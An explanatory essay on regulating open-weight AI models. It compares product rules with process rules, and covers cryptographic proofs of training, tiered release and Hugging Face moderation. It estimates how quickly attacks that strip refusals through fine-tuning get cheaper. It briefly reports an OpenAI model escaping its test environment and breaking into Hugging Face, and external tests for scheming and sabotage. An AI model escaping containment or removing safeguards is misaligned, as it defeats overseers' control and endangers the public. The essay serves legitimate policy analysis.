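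The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests that combined text, images and audio in 17 languages. It paired these requests with harmless ones that looked similar, to help catch a model that refuses too much. Both models performed much like other open-weight models in the internal tests. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

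### What outsiders can check

These laws and procedures all depend heavily on the developer's own account of what it did. The table separates what each one promises from what the public can verify.

| Rule or procedure | What the developer promises or reports | What the public can check | What the public cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | It tests the model and judges the risks acceptable before release. | Whether the company signed, and any summary it publishes. | The full report to the AI Office. |
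| SB 53 | It publishes a safety framework and a report on the model. | Whether the documents exist and what they say. | Passages the company has removed to protect trade secrets or security, and most of what its staff did. |
| Three risk zones | A developer that adopts them suspends the release of a red-zone model. | The definitions of the zones. | Whether the developer put a model in the right zone, unless it publishes its reasons and evidence. |
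| Staged release of GLM-5.3 | Z.AI evaluated the model before publishing the weights. | When each form of access became public, and how the published weights behave. | Whether a bad result would have stopped the release. |
| Assessment of Inkling | Thinking Machines found little added risk, even after fine-tuning the model to comply with harmful requests. | The published test scores, and how the weights behave when other people test or fine-tune them. | The scores of the company's own fine-tuned versions, and what result would have stopped the release. |

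The European AI Office can see much more than the public because it can demand documents and test models itself, so a provider that misdescribes its work risks a fine. California's attorney general can also sue a developer, and whistleblowers can reveal what a published framework leaves out.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model more freely than a hosted one. A university that doubts Thinking Machines' conclusion can download Inkling, remove its refusals and measure what it will do, without the company's permission. If the university finds a serious danger, it can show that the assessment was wrong, but by then other people will also have the weights.

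## Whether safety belongs to the product or to the developer's process

A university that finds a serious danger in a published model can't tell from the weights whether the developer was careless or unlucky. Supporters of product rules think the law should focus on the weights, while supporters of process rules think it should focus on the developer's conduct. Several recent writers think both approaches focus on the wrong thing.

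### The argument for product rules

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only the file reaches users.
2. Safety rules should govern what reaches users.
3. An inspector can measure how safe the file is.
4. Safety rules for open-weight models should therefore set requirements for the file.

Users get little from the developer besides the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but a quarter lacked specific information on safety, and only about a fifth came with an acceptable-use policy. Developers also rarely disclosed where a model's safety behaviour came from. If a developer trained its model partly on another model's answers, the new model may have picked up the other's pattern of refusals,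 and a hospital that builds on it has no way to know. An inspector could treat the card as part of the product, like the manual that comes with a chainsaw, so the premise that users receive only the weights needs just a small correction.

Rules for the published product make sense for the risks that publication creates, provided they also protect people who don't use the model. Most victims of a misused model will never have used it, but such rules can protect them, as rules on car brakes protect pedestrians. Product rules don't cover harm a developer causes before publication. A standard for published weights would not have helped when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

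Safety is hard to measure if it is a property of the weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If a model is safe only when nobody can make it dangerous, no capable open-weight model is safe and there is nothing to measure. An inspector can still measure how far a particular attack gets on a particular budget, as with the pass mark for Rowan, but that result goes out of date.

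An essay on biological risk, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates how quickly. Hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold. If both apply to attacks, they get 4.2 times cheaper every year:

cost after t years = cost today ÷ 4.2ᵗ

If only cheaper hardware is counted, costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year rather than 4.2. Rowan failed its virology test once the inspector had $10,000 to spend. The same attack would cost $1,000 after about 19 months at the faster rate, or after nearly seven years at the slower one, and Rowan would then fail the $1,000 test it passed on release. The faster rate is doubtful here because it is based on the cost of training models to a given standard, and the cost of removing a safeguard may not fall at the same pace.

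To keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard must cost about $27,000 to break today at the slower rate, or about $740,000 at the faster one. The essay puts the cost of breaking the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200, which is higher than Maiwald and colleagues' figure but still tiny. Those models have about 7 billion weights. The essay assumes that the cost might rise with size like this:

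cost = $200 × (number of weights ÷ 7 billion)ᵏ

For the cost of attacking a model with 70 billion weights to reach even the $27,000 target, k would have to be above 2, meaning that a model ten times as large would cost more than a hundred times as much to attack. The essay found no published measurements of k. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that some defences are stronger in larger models, but larger models may also relearn a subject from fewer examples, which helps the attacker.

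An inspector can therefore measure how well a file resists a specified attack at today's prices. A product rule can require a certain level of resistance, but it can't require that the file stay safe. The premise that safety is a property of the weights is weakest for refusals and strongest for knowledge the developer filtered out of the training data, because the absence of that knowledge can be measured in the weights.

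### The argument for process rules

The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody can undo publication:

1. The developer last controls the model just before it publishes the weights.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the model will be safe afterwards.
3. The law should demand only what people are able to do.
4. The law should therefore impose duties on the developer's conduct before release.

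The premises are nearly true, although a developer can still publish a corrected version later. But the conclusion doesn't follow. No carmaker can guarantee that its brakes will work in fifteen years, yet the law sets a standard for brakes. A standard for published weights never requires the impossible, because a developer can always comply by not publishing them. A rule against publishing a file that fails a test also creates a duty that the developer carries out before release. The argument shows that the duty must apply before release, but not whether it should concern the file or the work that produced it.

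A careful developer can also produce dangerous weights. OpenAI filtered the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no benefit, and it tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before releasing it. Process rules work well where people already know which process is reliable, but AI developers have no process as reliable as pasteurization. Heating milk to 72°C for 15 seconds almost certainly kills the dangerous bacteria, so an inspector can check a dairy's thermometer instead of every bottle.

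Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a duty to test also gives developers a reason to avoid discovering faults they can't fix. A developer is glad to learn about a fault it can fix. But if testers build the best hacking tool they can around the model and it works, the developer may have no fix, and will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing. OpenAI did train gpt-oss towards misuse and publish the results, so developers can overcome this incentive, but very few have done the same.

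The remaining objection is that much of the developer's conduct, including its testing, leaves no trace in the weights.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

Cryptography offers a partial answer. In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it.

1. Before training, it publishes checksums of its training data, its code and the model's starting weights. These reveal nothing useful, but they would expose any later substitution.
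2. It trains the model.
3. It produces a proof that this code, run on these data from these starting weights, yields a file with a particular checksum.
4. Anyone who downloads the weights can calculate their checksum and compare it with the one in the proof.

The code could include the filter for dangerous documents, so that the developer could prove it had filtered its data while keeping the data secret. The developer could also prove that it had run a specified worst-case fine-tuning test on the published file and obtained a particular score. The proof would be a separate record of the testing that outsiders could check.

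Gomes surveys this research and a related approach that uses secure hardware to certify the calculation. One such system, Laminator, lets developers prove properties such as a model's accuracy. Under the FlexHEG proposal, chipmakers would build tamper-proof processors into AI chips. These could confirm that a training run had stayed below a certain amount of computing without disclosing anything else about the run.

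None of this works yet for a frontier model. Gomes says that proofs about computing and model design at that scale are an active area of research. Most secure environments run on general-purpose processors, but in one comparison that Gomes cites, graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast, and data moved unprotected between the two kinds of chip. Older chips without the new features will stay in use for years.

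Even a perfect proof would establish only what the developer did. It could show that OpenAI had run its filter on the data for gpt-oss, but not that the filter was effective. A company could run twenty tests with different settings and submit a proof of only the most favorable one, unless a regulator made it commit to the settings in advance, as Zhang proposes for assumptions about attackers. Cryptography also cannot prove that a company would have cancelled the release if the result had been bad.

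### Safety as a matter of context

Narayanan and Kapoor think that, with a few exceptions, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. Their main concern is misuse. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, but otherwise looks like any other email. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are also ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

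Engineers in older fields also judge safety in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Nobody can list the conditions of use in this way for a model that people use for poetry, tax returns and laboratory work. This limits the comparison between Rowan's pass mark and a braking test, because all cars do much the same thing.

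Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally counted sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves because a model lacks the information to determine whether the person consented. But they added that a developer can reasonably have its model refuse to make any nude images, whereas having it refuse to write any emails would be absurd.

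That correction is more useful than the essay's title. It suggests that a safeguard in the weights is worth having when few legitimate users want what it blocks. By this test, developers should keep detailed methods for making a virus more infectious out of the model, but should not try to prevent phishing through the weights. Cullen (2024) argues similarly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that a blanket statement ruling out either is unhelpful.

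Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay reported that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least in the automated search for software flaws, but that claim now looks outdated. Stokel-Walker reports that in November 2026 George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that open-weight models were getting almost as good as frontier models and gave anyone that ability without guardrails. Kurtz sells protection against cyberattacks, but the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview support his warning.

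The context argument rules out certifying a file as safe for every use, but a regulator can still limit particular abilities. For example, whether a model's knowledge of virology does harm depends on who uses it and what equipment they have, but an inspector can test whether the model has that knowledge without knowing either.

### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) to divide the duties among everyone who handles a model. One company controls nearly everything about a hosted model, but publishing the weights splits that control. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to publish. A site such as Hugging Face controls how it checks uploaded files and what it shows about their origin. A company that builds a product controls what data and tools the model can reach and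 which actions need a person's approval, while users control whether they misuse it.

Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving, where each rule applies to whoever makes a particular decision. Carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

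Buytaert would block a model's release only if there were clear evidence both that publishing it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

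This division of duties works better with honest businesses than with criminals. A company that connects a model to its customer database should limit what the model can delete. A criminal who downloads the same model both builds the product and misuses it, so two of the four sets of duties fall on someone who will ignore them. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals controls that step, but may be anonymous and unable to pay for the resulting harm.

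Under this principle, a developer could also benefit from giving up control. A company that hosts a model must answer for what happens next year, while one that publishes the weights can say it no longer has any control. Buytaert answers that the developer did control the decision to publish. That is right, but it means that the developer must account, before publishing, for everything it will be unable to do afterward. Requiring clear evidence of catastrophic danger before anyone may block a release seems too lenient for a decision that nobody can reverse, especially if developers have little incentive to look for that evidence.

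### Openness as distribution, and release in tiers

Gomes objects to treating openness as if it settled how to regulate a model, calling it "merely a distribution property". Gomes focuses instead on how people distribute a model, whether they can change it, what hardware they run it on and who can inspect that use. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to stop from spreading in the 1990s because anyone could copy it. Chips are physical, so Gomes would let weights circulate and put the controls in the hardware.

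Gomes is right that openness is not a property of the file, since OpenAI could have kept the same gpt-oss weights on its own servers. But "merely" understates the effect of distribution, because publishing the weights also determines who can change them, where they run and whether anyone can inspect their use. Gomes criticises the EU's computing thresholds because removing refusals takes almost no computing, but the hardware proposal would also log training runs only above a threshold, so someone who removes a model's refusals in ten minutes on an old chip would escape both rules.

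Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They point out that one company may currently judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. Under their tiered approach, more capable models would face stricter conditions. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they suggest that developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, as hospitals restrict access to medical databases.

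The tiers combine product, process and context. The developer has to produce evidence about the file before release, and whether the model counts as safe also depends on defences elsewhere, such as whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. This makes the approach more realistic than a rule based only on product or process, but "demonstrated safety" is hard to measure for the same reasons as in the product argument. Someone also has to judge the demonstration. Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss under its own framework and without external oversight. METR reviewed the method but had no power over the decision.

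Tiers based on general capability would also miss some of the worst existing abuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in a 2024 report that people use models with well under 10 billion weights to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent (chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*).

### Two test cases

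Suppose two companies train a model from the same public recipe, with the same data and the same random starting weights, and end up with identical files. One spends four months testing its file, brings in outsiders and is ready to cancel the release. The other publishes on the day training ends. The companies differ only in conduct that doesn't change the weights, which excludes data filtering because different filtering would have produced different files.

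Suppose a third company publishes a model in 2027 after thorough testing shows that no realistic attacker could make it dangerous. By 2031, AI agents can fine-tune a model for anyone who asks, and new laboratory software supplies skills the model lacks. Together with these tools, the old model becomes seriously useful to a terrorist, though neither the file nor the record of what the company did has changed.

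| Position | Identical files | Dangerous years later |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Both files pass or both fail. | The file still meets the 2027 standard, but would fail a test with 2031 tools. |
| Process rule | Only the careless company breaks the rule. | The company did nothing wrong if it left a reasonable margin. |
| Safety depends on context (Narayanan and Kapoor) | The files are equally safe in the same hands. | The context has changed, so defences outside the model have to change. |
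| Responsibility follows control (Buytaert) | Each company answers for its decision to publish, and one decided badly. | Toolmakers, hosts and users now have most of the control. |
| Openness is a way of distributing (Gomes) | There is no difference, since anyone can copy and change either file. | Controls in the hardware might still limit what people do with the file. |
| Tiers of demonstrated safety (Özcan and colleagues) | Only the careful company has shown that it should publish. | The model belongs in a stricter tier, but nobody can move it there. |

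A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives an example similar to that of the identical files. A metal rod that meets a safety standard would be just as strong if the standard didn't exist, but it would then be foolish to put the rod in a car, because the driver would have no good reason to trust it. The manufacturer's care is evidence about the rod's strength, which matters most to people who can't test the rod themselves.

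In the case of the two companies, once the careful company publishes its test results, anyone can compare checksums and see that the results also apply to the careless company's file. Because the results are about the file itself, a tiered system would then have no safety reason to block the second copy.

The careless company still deserves a penalty because it didn't know what it was publishing, just as drivers over the alcohol limit break the law even if they get home safely. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 models from careful companies are unacceptably dangerous, and 200 in every 1,000 from careless ones. If an inspector's test before release catches nine out of ten dangerous models, 2 dangerous ones get through from the careful companies and 20 from the careless ones. A perfect test would catch them all, and the developer's conduct would no longer matter for the risks the test covers.

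The case for process rules depends on how good the product test is. In virology, an inspector can fine-tune the weights and measure which capabilities return, so rules on the developer's conduct add fairly little. They matter much more for hacking, where no good test may exist, and for dangers nobody has thought to test for.

The model from 2027 is a harder case for everybody. A regulator could have required a margin for falling costs. To cover five years, a safeguard would have to withstand an attack about 5 times as expensive as the one the regulator wants to rule out if only hardware improves, or about 1,300 times as expensive at the faster rate in the tamper-resistance essay. Careful forecasters could easily disagree by that much. New tools are even harder to allow for. Evo 2, an openly available model with 40 billion weights, learned from the DNA of over 128,000 species and produces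 genetic sequences. According to the essay, researchers used it in September 2025 to design a virus that infects *E. coli*, and the virus outperformed a natural one.

Punishing the company in 2031 for tools it couldn't have foreseen would be unfair, and it wouldn't get the file back. By then, the useful responses are limits on the new tools and defences outside the model, such as the stricter screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues recommend. The tamper-resistance essay therefore treats safeguards as a way to delay misuse while such defences are built.

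The 2027 model may also matter less as it ages. If people can download far better models in 2031, an attacker has little reason to use an old one. But if governments have restricted dangerous new models by then, the 2027 model could be the best one still in circulation, which would make it more valuable to an attacker.

### Product rules without a border

Strict product rules have tended to spread when a large market could turn away goods that broke them, but a free download doesn't pass through customs. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe loses no money if its model breaks a European rule, so it has no reason to redesign the model or to lobby for the same rule at home. The NTIA likewise said that the risks will persist despite American restrictions if other countries that can build such models don't restrict them too. American rules might also be challenged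 in court, because some lawyers argue that publishing weights is protected speech.

In another respect, free downloads help strict rules spread. A carmaker can sell a cleaner car in Europe and a dirtier one in Brazil. A developer can also publish two versions of a model, but Europeans can download the Brazilian one. If a European regulator holds the developer responsible for that, the developer has to make both versions comply. This is an extreme case of what Bradford calls non-divisibility, but it matters only to a developer with something to lose in Europe. Firm A, which earns its money from hosting, would probably make a single compliant model, but a research group abroad with no European customers would not.

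If the EU allowed cloud companies to rent out only models that had passed a test, the companies would have plenty to lose by breaking the rule. Most businesses would use the approved models, and developers who wanted those customers would submit their models for testing. The rule would have the least effect on models small enough to run on a laptop.

Gomes expects cloud providers and hosting platforms to also face liability under the EU's new product liability directive. The grounds Gomes lists are placing a product on the market, putting one's own name on it and substantially modifying it. These grounds fit a cloud company that sells access to a model under its own brand much better than a website that stores other people's files.

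Private companies can also restrict the distribution of models, without any government inspection. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from the companies that process its card payments. But users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and thousands of them soon reappeared on Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*. The payment companies had enforced a product rule against only one website.

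### Hugging Face as a checkpoint

Many people get open models from Hugging Face, so its content policy may affect what they can easily find more than most laws do. When the company revised the policy, it explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that moderating models is harder than moderating static content because it requires foreseeing the harm people might do with them. The company made consent a central value and preferred to let users and uploaders settle disputes themselves.

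A version of Hugging Face's content policy dated April 2025 regulates both users' conduct and the content itself. Users must take "appropriate steps" before uploading anything to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas labels this duty as applying to Australian users. The policy also restricts anything that attempts to generate malicious code, or that is "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face can remove content that breaks the policy and suspend the account behind it.

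"Designed to" refers to the maker's purpose, which a moderator can't measure in the weights. Someone who removes a model's refusals has designed it to answer everything, including requests for malware. This may help explain why Hugging Face took down a model whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks but left up thousands of others that could probably do similar things. Stokel-Walker questions how the platform applies its policy to these models, and thinks the matter has become more pressing since Nvidia bought the company.

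Enforcement has been uneven in other areas too. Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but still hosted equivalent models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In July 2026, the watchdog AI Forensics reported that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026: *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

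*Hugging Face*, a guide by the Australian regulator eSafety, notes that the security company Protect AI scans models on the platform for malicious code and that users can see the results before they download anything. These scans help protect users from malicious code in the files, but they don't test whether a model will help users write such code.

Hugging Face could add such a test. If someone uploads a derivative with its refusals removed, the tampering is already done, so an inspector would only have to send it a few hundred harmful requests and read the answers. For a new frontier model, Hugging Face could ask the developer for the results of a worst-case fine-tuning test and check that the uploaded file has the same checksum as the tested one. The site had more than two million models by 2025, so Hugging Face would have to start with the most popular ones. It would also have to retest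 altered copies, because even compressing a file changes its checksum.

Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. A cloud company that runs a model can do this because it handles the requests. A site that only stores a model's files can do little more than count downloads and respond to complaints.
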